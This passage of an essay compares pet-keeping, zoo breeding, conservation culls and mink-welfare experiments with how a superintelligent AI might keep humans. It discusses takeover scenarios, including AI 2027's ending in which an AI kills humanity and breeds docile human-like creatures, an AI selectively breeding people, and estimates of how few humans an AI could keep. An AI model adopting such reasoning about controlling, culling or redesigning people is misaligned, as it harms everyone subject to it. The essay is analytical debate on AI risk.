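| Crossbred dogs | 11.8 | 12.0 |

The figure of 4.5 years for French Bulldogs is almost certainly too low, because Teng and colleagues counted only dogs that had died, and few French Bulldogs had had time to reach old age. The Kennel Club, Britain's main register of pedigree dogs, recorded 2,771 new French Bulldogs in 2011 and 39,266 in 2020, so most of those alive during the study were young. *Demography and disorders of the French Bulldog population under primary veterinary care* found that half of those seen by vets in 2013 were no older than 1.3 years.

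McMillan and colleagues included living dogs in their calculations, which largely corrects for this. *Health status and disease prevalences in French bulldogs in Germany*, based on a survey of 574 dogs, gives a typical lifespan of 8.3 years.

In the larger study, flat-faced purebred dogs still died younger, with a median lifespan of 11.2 years, compared with 12.8 years for those with medium-length faces. But selective breeding doesn't always shorten life. McMillan and colleagues found that purebred dogs as a whole slightly outlived crossbreeds, and some small breeds typically reach 14 or 15.

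In *Come for the looks, stay for the personality?* (2020), the animal welfare scientist Rowena Packer and colleagues surveyed 2,168 owners of Pugs, Bulldogs and French Bulldogs, breeds prone to breathing problems. About 93% said they were likely to own the same breed again, and about two thirds would recommend it to others. Owners with a closer bond to their dog were more likely to want the breed again, and those whose dogs had more health problems were less likely.

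In an earlier paper on the same survey, *Great expectations, inconvenient truths* (2019), Packer and colleagues reported that about a fifth of the dogs had undergone surgery for a problem linked to their body shape. Yet 71% of owners rated their dog's health as very good or the best possible. The owners volunteered for the survey, so they may have been unusually devoted, but this test is about devoted owners. Their love for one dog seems to have increased demand for more dogs with the same defects.

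Governments have begun to restrict the breeding of dogs with traits likely to cause suffering. Of the eight European countries that Andersen and colleagues studied, all except Denmark had some rule against it, though vague rules are hard to apply. In Norway an animal protection society went to court over two breeds, the Bulldog and the Cavalier King Charles Spaniel. Many Cavaliers develop heart disease, and some have skulls too small for their brains, which can cause severe pain.

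An appeal court allowed Bulldog breeding to continue, but in 2023 the Norwegian Supreme Court upheld the ruling that breeding Cavaliers broke the animal welfare law. The breed had so little healthy variation left that carefully matching Cavaliers with one another was unlikely to solve the problem. Crossing them with other breeds in a serious scientific programme could still be lawful. The case arose because some people who cared about dogs were willing to overrule others who loved Cavaliers. Like farm animals, the dogs needed outsiders with power over their breeders.

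### Indoors, alone and given up

Most American cats never go outdoors, while most British cats can come and go, often through a cat flap. American vets tend to recommend keeping cats indoors, because cars, fights and infections kill cats, and because cats kill birds. British welfare charities more often recommend letting them out, because cats like to hunt, climb and patrol a territory. Owners in both countries want their cats to be happy, but they weigh safety against freedom differently, so a cat's freedom depends partly on where it is born, which it can't choose.

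Among pets, cats with a cat flap come closest to being free to leave, and some do move in with a neighbour who feeds them better. Few owners could give a dog the same freedom in a town, since it might bite someone or cause a crash.

Many dogs also spend much of the day alone because their owners are at work. Dogs are sociable, and some bark, chew the furniture or soil the floor when left alone. According to Andersen and colleagues, Sweden limits how long an owner may leave a dog alone and sets minimum requirements for walks. The German government proposed at least two outings a day, totalling an hour. Denmark and the United States had no rules on how private owners house or exercise their dogs.

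Leaving a dog alone for long hours doesn't serve the owner's motive for keeping it, because an owner who wants its company gets none while at work. A richer owner might work less or pay a dog walker. Deciding whom the dog lives with does serve that motive. Most of the countries that Andersen and colleagues compared set a legal minimum age for selling puppies, usually eight weeks. The buyer then takes the puppy from its mother and siblings for good, and it lives with whichever people and animals the buyer prefers.

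Technology could give pets a little more choice of company. Jones describes a system that lets pet parrots start video calls with other parrots, though owners still decide which birds can answer.

Some owners stop wanting their pets. Shelter Animals Count, an organisation that collects data from American shelters, estimated that 5.8 million dogs and cats entered shelters and rescue groups in 2024. About 60% came in as strays and 30% were given up by their owners. Shelters found new homes for about 4.2 million animals and killed about 607,000, roughly one for every ten that arrived. Some of those killed were dying or dangerous, but others were just hard to find homes for.

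The number was far higher in the 1970s, when common estimates put it at more than ten million a year. Neutering probably accounts for much of the fall, along with adoption campaigns. This is the best argument for the American approach, because neutering means fewer animals are born with nobody to look after them. The argument applies less to an owner who could reliably keep a dog from mating.

Owners often give up a dog because of its behaviour. *Dog Neuter, Yes or No?* lists aggression, destructiveness and soiling the house among the main causes. In most of the places that Andersen and colleagues studied, an owner is allowed to have a healthy dog killed simply because it is unwanted. Austria, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands require a reason such as incurable illness or dangerous behaviour, and Dutch owners must first try training.

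Vets in New South Wales, Australia, may cut out a dog's vocal cords to stop it barking, but only if everything else has failed and the dog would otherwise have to be put down.

### Dominance and affection

The geographer Yi-Fu Tuan argued that such treatment is part of what makes an animal a pet. In *Dominance and Affection* (1984), he described affection as "dominance with a human face", not the opposite of dominance. In his account, power produces a pet when combined with affection and a victim otherwise. The owner enjoys both the animal and being able to shape it.

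Besides dogs, Tuan applied this to goldfish bred for bulging eyes, trees that gardeners dwarfed by cutting and binding them, and people. European courts kept dwarfs for amusement, and rich households in eighteenth-century England kept Black children as pages, dressed them in fine clothes and sometimes put silver collars on them. Some masters were fond of their pages, but a page could still lose his place when he grew up and was no longer a charming child.

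Tuan's thesis fits the flat-faced dogs well. It fits less well with an owner who adopts an old mongrel from a shelter and wants only its company. That owner still has power over the dog but shows little wish to reshape it. Affection also restrains power, since people who love a dog rarely beat it or let it starve. Tuan's examples show that love and control can go together, even when the one controlled is human, but not that love always comes with a wish to control.

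Gary Francione, an American law professor, thinks people should stop keeping pets, and made the case with Anna Charlton in the essay *The case against pets* (2016). A pet is legally property, so beyond a low legal minimum, its owner decides how much its interests count. An owner can treat a dog like a child, leave it in a yard or have it killed.

Francione and Charlton think domestication is wrong, even with better laws and a kind owner, because it leaves animals dependent on people. People decide when a domestic animal eats, whether it goes out and who it meets, and breeders have made it eager to please the people it depends on. Francione and Charlton live with rescued dogs, and believe that people should care for the pets already alive but bring no more into existence.

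Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka defend a reformed kind of pet-keeping in *Zoopolis* (2011). They agree that animals shouldn't be property, but deny that dependence is degrading. Everyone depends on others as a child, and many people depend on others all their lives because of a disability. A decent society finds out what dependent people want and helps them get it. Donaldson and Kymlicka would similarly treat domestic animals as fellow citizens, and have people who know the animals well interpret their wishes.

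They also object that ending domestication would require people to stop every domestic animal from breeding. A plan to free dogs from human control would therefore begin by controlling them more than people ever have. Francione can reply that a dog that is never conceived loses nothing, but living dogs would still lose the chance to mate and raise young, without their consent.

Dogs may also be less helpless than Francione suggests. Most of the world's dogs aren't pets in the Western sense. They wander around villages and towns, live largely on scraps and choose their own mates. Their lives are often short and hungry, and many of their puppies die. Few owners who had seen such a life would want it for their own dog, though we don't know which life the dog would prefer.

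Donaldson and Kymlicka have the better argument about dependence. If depending on others were enough to make a life not worth starting, many human lives would not be worth starting either. Francione's point about property is harder to answer, because even a devoted owner can change their mind, and many animals are in shelters because their owners did.

### The ten conditions at home

These grades assume a dog or cat in a prosperous household that wants its company.

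| Condition | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food and shelter | Needed | Owners want the animal to live and be content, and are more likely to overfeed it than starve it |
| Health care and pain relief | Needed | Owners suffer when the animal does, though many buy breeds prone to illness |
| Freedom from fear | Needed | A frightened animal is poor company |
| Normal behaviour | Tolerated | Owners enjoy play, but discourage hunting, digging, barking and scent-marking |
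| Chosen company | Sacrificed | The owner wants the animal's company and picks its household |
| Movement | Sacrificed for dogs, tolerated for many cats | Most owners don't want a pet that can leave for good |
| Reproduction | Sacrificed | Owners want a particular animal, and not its unplanned young |
| An unaltered body and lineage | Body tolerated, lineage sacrificed | Surgery is optional, but people choose animals bred to be tame and appealing |
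| A full lifespan | Needed while the owner's attachment lasts | Owners grieve for their own pets, but unwanted ones may die young |
| Power to contest the keeper's decisions | Tolerated | A whining dog may get its walk, and inspectors can act against cruelty |

A pet does much better than a laboratory mouse or a meat chicken, because its owner's affection directly supports its health, its peace of mind and, usually, its survival into old age. But even rich and loving owners, in both Norway and the United States, deny pets the choice of their company, reproduction and control over their lineage, so these still count as things that keepers reliably sacrifice. A dog's freedom to leave also counts, although owners withhold it partly for the dog's own safety.

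The grade for lineage depends on what counts as alteration. Someone who adopts a mongrel hasn't paid a breeder to alter it. But the mongrel still descends from animals that people kept because they were tame, and almost nobody who wants a pet would choose a wolf instead.

### An AI that liked people, or wanted to be liked

An AI might keep people for affection if training had left it with something like fondness for them. It might also want their approval, a plausible by-product of developers rewarding the outputs they like.

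The two motives would have different results, because someone who is fond of a friend wants that particular friend, while someone who craves applause may be satisfied with any audience. *AI 2027* describes the second case. In its darker ending, the AI has killed humanity and rebuilt the Earth for its own research. It has also engineered human-like creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit all day in office-like rooms, looking at reports of what is going on and excitedly approving of everything, because this satisfies some of the AI's drives.

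These creatures are a new breed, not people whom the AI spared. The AI kept and strengthened the useful trait and removed the human traits that interfered with it. Real people would make a poor audience for such an AI because they criticise, get bored and might object to its plans. The creatures, like the stored brain scans, are only a detail in the story.

The comparison with corgis is still apt. People bred dogs to enjoy human company but wiped out wolves across Britain and most of the United States, mainly to protect livestock. The world now has thousands of dogs for every wolf. Someone who looked only at the number of dogs might wrongly conclude that humans had treated wolves very kindly.

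*Are we the Wolves now?*, a short forum post, imagines a slower version in which an AI breeds living humans to be calm, agreeable and predictable. Their descendants might suffer less than people do now and be unable to mind what had happened to them. A fox-breeding experiment that began in Siberia in 1959 suggests that such a change need not take many generations. Scientists bred only the foxes that were least afraid of people, and within about ten generations some cubs whined for attention and licked the researchers like dogs. The foxes came from fur farms, where breeders had probably already made them somewhat tamer, so wild animals might have taken longer.

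An AI that was fond of particular people would be safer to live with. Few owners would swap their old dog for a healthier or more obedient one, even for free. But when the dog dies, many go to a breeder and choose the next one by its looks or temperament. Their love for the old dog does little to protect the dogs that come after it. Similarly, an AI might look after everyone now alive tenderly and still decide what sort of people should be born next.

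Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, hopes for a better kind of affection from AI. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed building AI systems with something like maternal instincts. He doubted that people could keep a much more intelligent machine submissive. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. Evolution and social pressure have made her unable to ignore its crying. Hinton admitted that he didn't know how engineers could build such an instinct.

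The mother in Hinton's analogy is a better model than a pet owner in one important way, because a good mother wants her child to flourish on its own terms. Most mothers wouldn't breed children for flatter faces, as people have done with Pugs. But pet-keeping comes partly from parental instincts directed at other animals. Humans evolved an attraction to large eyes and round faces because it helped their babies survive, and the same attraction now leads people to buy Pugs. An AI with an imperfect copy of a mother's instinct might likewise prefer something more babyish than an adult human.

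The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection matters even if the maternal instinct works perfectly. A mother makes nearly every decision for her baby, but she expects to hand those decisions over as the child grows up. Adults living with a superintelligence might never become capable enough, by its standards, to take them over, so it could love them and still make their decisions for the rest of their lives.

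## Animals kept so that their kind survives

A zoo that breeds Sumatran tigers wants them to still exist in a hundred years. No tiger now alive will live that long, so the zoo's aim concerns the whole line of animals more than any one of them. While a pet owner who loses a beloved dog has lost what mattered to them, a breeding programme can lose a tiger and still succeed if the others have enough cubs.

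### A species and its members

Michael Soulé, a founder of conservation science, wrote in *What Is Conservation Biology?* (1985) that conservation protects natural processes, "not the welfare of individuals". He thought that the variety of living things and the evolution that produced it were good in themselves, though he admitted that nobody could prove this. Evolution in nature can't go on without hunger, disease and predators, so a biologist who rescues an abandoned fledgling does nothing for its species.

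Soulé allowed one exception. If very few animals of a kind are left, rescuing one may help, because it might still have young. On this view, an animal's claim to help depends on how many others of its kind are left. Soulé objected to needless cruelty but considered it a separate matter, and he wanted the conservation and animal welfare movements to stay politically separate.

A year earlier, the philosopher Mark Sagoff had gone further, arguing in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics* (1984) that nobody can consistently be both an animal liberationist and an environmentalist. He began with Peter Singer's view that animal suffering matters as much as similar human suffering, which seems to oblige people to relieve it wherever they reasonably can. Most of that suffering happens in the wild. A lioness may have 20 cubs and a cod a million young, but if numbers stay level, only about one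 survives to replace each parent. The rest starve, freeze, fall ill or get eaten.

Sagoff argued that someone who took Singer's principle seriously would feed wild animals surplus grain laced with contraceptives, heat their dens and turn national parks into humane farms. An environmentalist must find this absurd, because it would destroy the wilderness that parks exist to protect. Environmentalists would sacrifice individual animals to keep an ecosystem intact, and Singer's followers would have to be willing to do the reverse.

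One reply is that animals have a right not to be harmed but no right to be rescued. Sagoff anticipated this, pointing out that basic human rights include help against starvation and that it would be odd if "rights" meant something weaker for animals. Jamieson (1998), in *Animal Liberation is an Environmental Ethic*, replied differently, arguing that someone who thinks only feeling beings matter in themselves can still value forests and species very highly. In practice the two camps often want the same thing, because clearing a forest harms both the species and the animals in it. They disagree when saving a species means hurting animals, and Ramp and Bekoff partly blame this old dispute for the lack of concern for animal welfare in conservation decisions.

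### How zoos choose parents

American zoos run more than 500 joint breeding programmes, according to Lincoln Park Zoo's *Matchmaker Make Me a Match*. European zoos run a similar number. *Genomics‐informed management of ex situ populations* (van Oosterhout, Helsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72% of the species in the European programmes are threatened. About two thirds of these programmes serve as insurance in case the wild population dies out.

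Zoos avoid mating close relatives, whereas breeders of laboratory mice mate brothers with sisters to make the animals alike. Inbreeding usually harms the young. *Genetics and extinction* (Frankham, 2005) cites a study in which inbred young died more often than other young in 41 of 44 captive mammal populations. On average, young born to a brother and sister had a 33% higher death rate.

To avoid this, each programme keeps a studbook, a family tree of every animal in it. Biologists use it to work out how closely any two animals are related. Two animals' kinship is the chance that copies of a gene drawn at random, one from each animal, descend from a single copy in a shared ancestor. It is zero for unrelated animals and normally a quarter for full siblings. An animal's mean kinship is the average of its kinship with every animal in the population, including itself. Mean kinship is high for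 animals with many living relatives and low for those with few.

The animals with the lowest mean kinship get priority for breeding, because they carry genes that few others have. The AZA Population Management Center's *Population Management Guidelines* (2020), written for members of the American zoo association (AZA), advise pairing an animal from a small family with one from another small family. If it mated with an animal from a large family, their offspring would carry both rare and common genes, and a zoo couldn't spread the rare ones without also spreading the common ones. The biologists Jonathan Ballou and Robert Lacy proposed this method in 1994 after finding that it worked better than random mating or simply avoiding inbreeding. *16 Years of breed management brings substantial improvement in population genetics*, a study of a rare horse breed, reports that zoo associations everywhere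 now use it.

For example, the 98 zoo hippos in a plan by AZA (2014) had an average mean kinship of 0.0528. Subtracting that from one gives their gene diversity, 94.7%, which is the share of the wild population's diversity that they still had. They descended from 33 founders, but some families had bred much more than others, so the population was only as diverse as one descended equally from about nine and a half founders.

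Every one to three years, planners decide whether each animal should breed, with which partner, and whether to move it to another zoo. Members of the strictest American programmes agree to follow these instructions, according to *One year later*, an evaluation of the plans. The guidelines suggest moving young animals out of the group they grew up in before they are old enough to breed, and sending those with many relatives to zoos that exhibit animals but don't breed them. Keepers give others contraceptives or house them with their own sex. The rarity of a tiger's genes may therefore determine whether it is sent across a continent to mate with an unfamiliar tiger or never mates at all.

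### How many people would be enough?

Most zoo programmes aim to keep 90% of the wild population's gene diversity for 100 years, a standard that *Continued collaboration of ex situ and in situ programs is critical*, a study of an endangered frog, describes as generally accepted. The first European programmes, in the 1980s, aimed for 200 years. Population geneticists use a short formula to work out how many animals such an aim requires:

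H(t)/H(0) = (1 − 1/(2Nₑ))ᵗ

H(0) is the gene diversity at the start, which is the chance that two copies of a gene picked at random from the population differ. H(t) is the same chance after t generations. Nₑ is the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would lose diversity at the same rate as the real one. In the idealised population, animals mate at random and are equally likely to become parents.

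Each animal has two copies of a gene, so Nₑ parents have 2Nₑ copies between them. Two copies picked at random from the next generation have a 1 in 2Nₑ chance of coming from the same parental copy and so being identical. The population therefore loses 1/(2Nₑ) of its genetic diversity every generation.

At 25 years per human generation, 100 years is four generations. Setting the left side to 0.9 and t to 4 gives an Nₑ of about 19. The real population would have to be larger, because some people have many children and others have none. *Effective population size/adult population size ratios in wildlife*, Frankham's earlier review, found that the effective size of wild populations averages about a tenth of the actual size. The last column of the table applies that ratio to people.

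| Years | Human generations | Effective size needed | People, if the effective size is a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4 | about 19 | about 190 |
| 200 | 8 | about 38 | about 380 |
| 1,000 | 40 | about 190 | about 1,900 |

An AI could meet the zoos' standard for a thousand years by keeping about one person in four million, or fewer if it decided who had children. The hippos' effective population size was as high as a third of their actual number partly because zoos try to equalize family sizes. An AI with little room for people would therefore have a reason to choose their partners, but if it had plenty of room it could keep more people and let them choose for themselves.

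These numbers are too low for safety. The formula assumes a stable population size, so it ignores epidemics and runs of male births. Soulé estimated that such bad luck becomes a serious danger at between 10 and 30 individuals, and he expected lasting harm from inbreeding at effective sizes below 50 to 100. An effective population of 19 would meet the zoos' aim but still be in danger.

Gene diversity is also a poor measure of rare versions of genes. Fuerst and Maruyama (1986) showed that a population can lose these at a different rate than it loses gene diversity. A version that one person in a thousand carries adds almost nothing to H, but a small group of founders would probably lack it, and their descendants might need it against some future disease. The formula also leaves out natural selection, including selection for animals that cope well with captivity.

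The worst damage may come after the planning period ends. Van Oosterhout and colleagues simulated breeding programmes with between 2 and 20 founders and found that harm from inbreeding peaked around the tenth generation. The survivors never fully regained the health and fertility of their wild ancestors. For humans, the tenth generation would come after about 250 years. The simulations describe typical zoo populations and don't predict what would happen to any particular species, let alone humans.

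People would also want to preserve more than genes. In Australia, zoo-bred regent honeyeaters, which are endangered songbirds, grew up singing differently from wild ones, and keepers now teach them the wild song. A few hundred people raised from birth by machines could have 90% of humanity's gene diversity but speak no human language.

### Healthy animals without a place

Copenhagen Zoo killed a healthy young giraffe called Marius in February 2014. Its scientific director, Bengt Holst, said in a statement quoted by National Geographic (2014) that the European programme already had plenty of giraffes with similar genes and that the zoo's own herd had no place for Marius. The zoo turned down offers from other zoos and 500,000 euros from a private individual. According to Channel 4 (2014), the zoo said that moving him to another zoo would cause inbreeding. Staff fed much of the carcass to the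 lions. The next month the zoo also killed four of its lions, according to DW's *Giraffe killing defended* (2014).

Marius's kind, the reticulated giraffe, now counts as endangered in the wild, but it did not at the time, as National Geographic pointed out in a second article.

Holst rejected castration and contraception. Copenhagen Zoo lets its animals mate and raise young because doing so is a large part of their natural behaviour, then kills some of the offspring at about the age when they would leave their parents. American zoos mostly prevent the births instead, as American pet owners do by neutering. A giraffe in Copenhagen may have a fuller family life than one in Chicago, but its calf may be killed at two. In 2014 the director of the European zoo association told the BBC that its members killed perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 healthy animals a year, including animals as small as tadpoles and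 as large as giraffes.

In July 2025 Nuremberg Zoo killed 12 of its 43 Guinea baboons. Nuremberg Zoo (2025) called the killing unavoidable because the group had far outgrown a house meant for 25 adults and their young. Euronews (2025) reported that crowding had led to more conflicts among the baboons. The zoo had already tried contraception and moving animals elsewhere. It fed six of the bodies to its predators, according to DW's *Germany* (2025).

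Animal welfare groups filed criminal complaints. In *Baboon killing*, the German Animal Welfare Federation also disputed the zoo's conservation argument, arguing that there was no prospect of releasing Guinea baboons into the wild. If the Federation is right, the programme served only to maintain a zoo population.

More space would have saved the 12 baboons, at least for a while. But a healthy population keeps producing young until it fills the space it has. The American hippos were increasing by 3.1% a year, fast enough to double in about 23 years. A zoo that doubled their space would have to choose between contraception and killing once they filled it. If an AI gave people a fixed territory, however generous, it would eventually face a similar choice unless they limited their own numbers.

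### Owls and condors

Preserving one species can also involve killing animals of another. Logging destroyed much of the northern spotted owl's habitat in the old forests of the American Pacific coast, and then the barred owl, a larger and less fussy relative from the east, took over much of what was left. In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a plan that allows trained shooters to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years.

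The plan is based on a field experiment by David Wiens and colleagues (2021), in which spotted owls declined by 0.2% a year in areas where shooters had removed barred owls and by 12.1% a year in similar areas where they hadn't. Killing barred owls therefore seems to work, though people may have to keep doing it for as long as they want spotted owls to survive.

Animal welfare groups sued to stop the plan, while a timber industry group supported it, partly because cancelling it could have delayed logging. In October 2025 the US Senate voted 72 to 25 against a resolution to overturn it. The plan remained in force after the vote, and the lawsuits were still undecided.

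A barred owl presumably feels a shotgun wound as much as a spotted owl would. Someone who counts only the welfare of individual birds would find it hard to justify shooting hundreds of thousands of barred owls to save a few thousand spotted owls. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service treats the two differently because barred owls are common and spotted owls may soon be gone. An AI that reasoned the same way might protect humans if it considered them rare, but it might also kill them if it considered them common and a threat to something it would rather keep.

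The California condor is one of the successes of this approach. By 1982 only about 22 were left. Biologists caught the last wild one in 1987, against the wishes of some conservationists who would rather have let the species die out in freedom. Keepers removed eggs so that the females would lay again, and fed many of the chicks with hand puppets that looked like adult condors, to stop them growing attached to people. Releases began in 1992. There are now more than 500 condors, most of them in the wild.

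Field teams closely manage even the free condors. The birds swallow fragments of lead bullets in the carcasses they eat, so the teams regularly trap them, test their blood and treat those with lead poisoning. This is an example of Soulé's exception, since each condor gets medical care that no pigeon would. Vets who rid the captured birds of parasites may also have wiped out a species of louse that lived only on condors, a loss that few people have regretted.

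### Longer lives in smaller spaces

The survival of a species doesn't guarantee its members good lives, or even long ones. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb et al., 2008) compared elephants in European zoos with populations elsewhere. Half of the female African elephants born in zoos had died by the age of about 17. In Amboseli National Park in Kenya, the equivalent age was 56 for elephants that died naturally, and about 36 including those killed by people. For Asian elephants, it was about 19 in zoos and 42 in the timber camps of Myanmar, where the animals haul logs.

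Elephants are unusual. In *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence*, Morgane Tidière and colleagues (2016) studied 59 species of mammals and found that 84% lived longer in zoos than in the wild. The advantage was greatest for species with short, fast lives, whose members often die early in the wild from predators or hunger. Long-lived species gained less, because their adults already survive well in the wild. This suggests that being kept in a zoo would do less to lengthen the life of a long-lived animal like a human, though an AI might have medicine good enough to change that.

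An animal can live long and still be miserable. In *Captivity effects on wide-ranging carnivores*, Clubb and Mason (2003) found that how far a species roams in the wild best predicts how much it paces in captivity and how many of its young die. Polar bears did particularly badly, and their typical enclosure was about a millionth of the size of their smallest natural range. Clubb and Mason concluded that zoos should either greatly improve conditions for wide-ranging carnivores or stop keeping them.

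A richer zoo could build larger enclosures, but hardly one the size of the Arctic. An AI in control of the Earth would have the space, but whether it used that space for people would depend on what it counted as preservation. A polar bear that paces all day can still breed, so an AI that cared only about the survival of the species might not give people much room.

### Musk and the chimpanzees

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, offered the best-known version of the hope that an AI would preserve us. In a Fox News interview with Tucker Carlson that April, he said that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because humans are an interesting part of it. He said that people could hunt down every chimpanzee but don't, because they are glad that chimpanzees exist and aspire to protect their habitats.

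Many people are glad that chimpanzees still exist. Rich countries have almost entirely stopped using them in invasive experiments, and every country where they live has laws to protect them. But only about 170,000 to 300,000 are left in the wild, perhaps a fifth of the number in 1900, though nobody counted them then. Hjalmar Kühl and colleagues (2017) estimated that the western subspecies declined by 80% between 1990 and 2014. Stefanie Heinicke and colleagues (2019) found that only about 17% of western chimpanzees lived in highly protected areas such as national parks.

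People reduce chimpanzee numbers by clearing forest for farms and mines, hunting for meat, and passing on diseases, but few of them hate chimpanzees. Musk is right that humans haven't chosen to exterminate chimpanzees, but most of the chimpanzee population has been lost without anyone intending it. If an AI treated us the same way, humanity would survive, but most people might die.

A defender of Musk could reply that chimpanzees suffer because people are poor or in competition with each other. A farmer in Guinea who needs a field can't put apes first, whereas Greenblatt estimates that sparing humans would take almost none of a powerful AI's resources. This is a good reply to the evidence from habitat loss, but it works only if the AI wants humans to survive.

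Musk's reason is that humans are interesting. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply, as they did about symmetry, that the AI could probably turn our matter into something it liked better. If it valued us as a piece of history, a record might satisfy it, such as our brains preserved in amber or a file describing how our atoms were arranged.

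Conservationists are also turning to frozen cells, though as a backup for live animals. Soulé expected in 1985 that zoos might one day store many species as frozen sperm, eggs and embryos. European zoos now run a shared bank of tissue samples, and scientists have cloned black-footed ferrets and Przewalski's horses from preserved cells. Laboratories freeze unused strains of mice so they can stop keeping live ones. Zoos don't freeze cells for that purpose, but a keeper who cared only that a species could exist again might.

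### What would a preserver change?

Yudkowsky and Soares have a second reply, which applies even if an AI wants living humans. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, they grant for the sake of argument that an AI has a humanlike wish to preserve nature. They argue that our other tastes and values decide which parts of nature we preserve. People campaign for pandas, but few have heard of the giant earwig or the gastric-brooding frog, both now extinct.

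Those values would also determine what we changed if we had the power. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in the wounds of living animals, and the maggots cause terrible pain as they eat the flesh. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that most people would leave this unchanged if they could engineer the maggots to numb their victims, or the flies to lay their eggs in plants. An AI might find something in human minds equally unpleasant, and could then breed new humans without music or loneliness and consider humanity well preserved.

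The screwworm is better evidence for their argument than they say. The United States spent decades breeding screwworms in factories, sterilising them with radiation and releasing them so that wild females would lay infertile eggs. The method cleared the fly from North America and most of Central America, although it has since spread north again. The people in charge saw no need to preserve the fly there.

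However, the people who work hardest to preserve species are among the least willing to redesign them. In his principles, Soulé prefers nature to artifice, and zoos go to great trouble to breed tigers that are no tamer or prettier than wild ones. People who would re-engineer the screwworm are closer to Sagoff's animal liberationists, because they care about the animals it eats. So an AI with a purely conservationist motive might leave human nature alone. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that such a pure motive is unlikely, and it is rare among humans.

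Even an AI with a pure motive for preserving humans might be unpleasant to live under. If it wanted authentic humans, it might refuse to cure cancer, since cancer has always been part of human life. It might also stop people from editing their children's genes or merging their minds with machines, much as zoo managers often separate closely related animals that would readily interbreed, because hybrids would blur the line between two species.

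### The ten conditions in zoos and reserves

The grades depend heavily on where the animals are kept. A zoo programme has few animals and little space, while managers of a large reserve can mostly leave the animals to run their own lives.

| Condition | Zoo breeding programme | Protected wild population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food and shelter | Needed: the animals must live long enough to breed | Needed for the population, but individuals may starve |
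| Health care and pain relief | Needed for breeding animals, tolerated for the rest | Tolerated, unless numbers are tiny, as with condors |
| Freedom from fear | Tolerated: calm animals breed better, but many breed anyway | Sacrificed where predators are part of what managers want to preserve |
| Normal behaviour | Tolerated, but needed if the zoo plans to release them | Needed: the animals have to feed and defend themselves |
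| Chosen company | Sacrificed: planners choose groups and partners | Tolerated: managers move animals only when a group is too isolated |
| Movement | Sacrificed: an escaped animal is lost to the programme | Tolerated up to the edge of the reserve |
| Reproduction | Sacrificed: planners decide who breeds and who doesn't | Needed, and mostly left to the animals |
| An unaltered body and lineage | Lineage needed, body tolerated: some keepers clip birds' wings | Needed: wild traits are the point |
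| A full lifespan | Tolerated while there is room | Tolerated: managers may cull when numbers grow too high |
| Power to contest the keeper's decisions | Tolerated: courts and protesters act for the animals | Tolerated, for the same reason |

Chosen company, movement and reproduction count as sacrificed in the zoo but not in the reserve. A conservationist with unlimited land would usually choose the reserve, so these three fail the test for a reliable sacrifice. In this respect, keeping animals to preserve their kind is kinder than keeping them out of affection, because the keeper gains from the animal's independence. Most condor biologists hope the birds will one day manage without them, which few pet owners hope for their dogs.

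Humans could still lose control over reproduction if they stopped having enough children. Birth rates in most rich countries are already too low to keep the population steady without immigration. That hardly matters while there are billions of people. But if there were only two thousand and many of them didn't want children, a keeper that wanted the species to last would have a reason to overrule them, much as zoos artificially inseminate giant pandas that won't mate.

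## Two further motives: respect for the animal's wishes, and payment by others

A keeper who cared mainly about what a giant panda wants would leave it alone if it refused to mate. Hardly anyone keeps animals purely to give them what they want, but many people give an animal's wishes some weight, including scientists who study welfare, sanctuary staff, and voters who have never met the animals concerned. They all have to work out what an animal wants even though it can't tell them in words.

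### What a mink will do for a swim

Fur farmers raise American mink in wire cages about 90 centimetres long, 40 wide and 30 high, each with a nest box. A wild mink patrols a territory one to four kilometres long and dives for some of its prey. Critics said caged mink must be frustrated. The industry replied that mink which stayed healthy and bred well had evidently adapted to cages. In *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) tried to settle the dispute by making mink work for what they wanted.

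A draft of their paper, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, describes the set-up. Eight male and eight female mink each lived alone in a farm cage joined to seven compartments. One gave access to a pool 1.5 metres long, with water 20 centimetres deep. Five others held, respectively, a platform at the top of a two-metre climb, a second nest made of hay, toys such as tennis balls, a plastic tunnel, and unfamiliar objects such as traffic cones, which the researchers changed daily. The seventh was empty, to show how hard a mink would work for extra space alone. A mink had to push open a one-way door to enter a compartment. Every seven days, the researchers changed the weight on the doors, using weights between zero and 1.25 kilograms, roughly the weight of a female mink.

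A heavy door is a kind of price, so the team borrowed four measures from economics:

- total expenditure, the effort a mink spent on reaching a compartment over the six weeks
- reservation price, the heaviest door it would push to get there
- consumer surplus, the area under a graph of visits against door weight, which estimates how much the mink gained from being able to visit
- price elasticity of demand, the rate at which visits fell as the door got heavier

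Elasticity is the slope of the line when the logarithm of visits is plotted against the logarithm of weight. If doubling the weight halves the visits, the elasticity is −1. If the visits hardly change, the elasticity is close to zero, and the mink is treating the compartment as a necessity. The pool ranked first on all four measures.

The team then blocked 14 of the mink from one resource at a time, for 24 hours each, and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50% when they had no food and by 34% when they had no pool. It did not rise when they lost the spare nest or the empty compartment. Mason and colleagues found no significant difference between the food and pool increases, but 14 animals are too few to show that mink mind both losses equally. Cortisol also helps the body release energy, and when the mink had no pool, it rose most in those that became most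 active, so some of the increase may reflect exertion.

It is harder to tell whether a mink misses a pool it has never had. These mink came from a line that had lived in captivity for more than seventy generations, and they still wanted to swim once they could. But the researchers had given them a pool before taking it away. Vinke describes swimming water as one of the most discussed requirements for farmed mink, and *To swim or not to swim*, by Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, reviews how to interpret the animals' motivation. If a mink only misses water after trying it, a farmer can avoid frustrating it by never giving it a pool. The same reasoning would excuse a keeper who raised people in ignorance of everything they might otherwise want.

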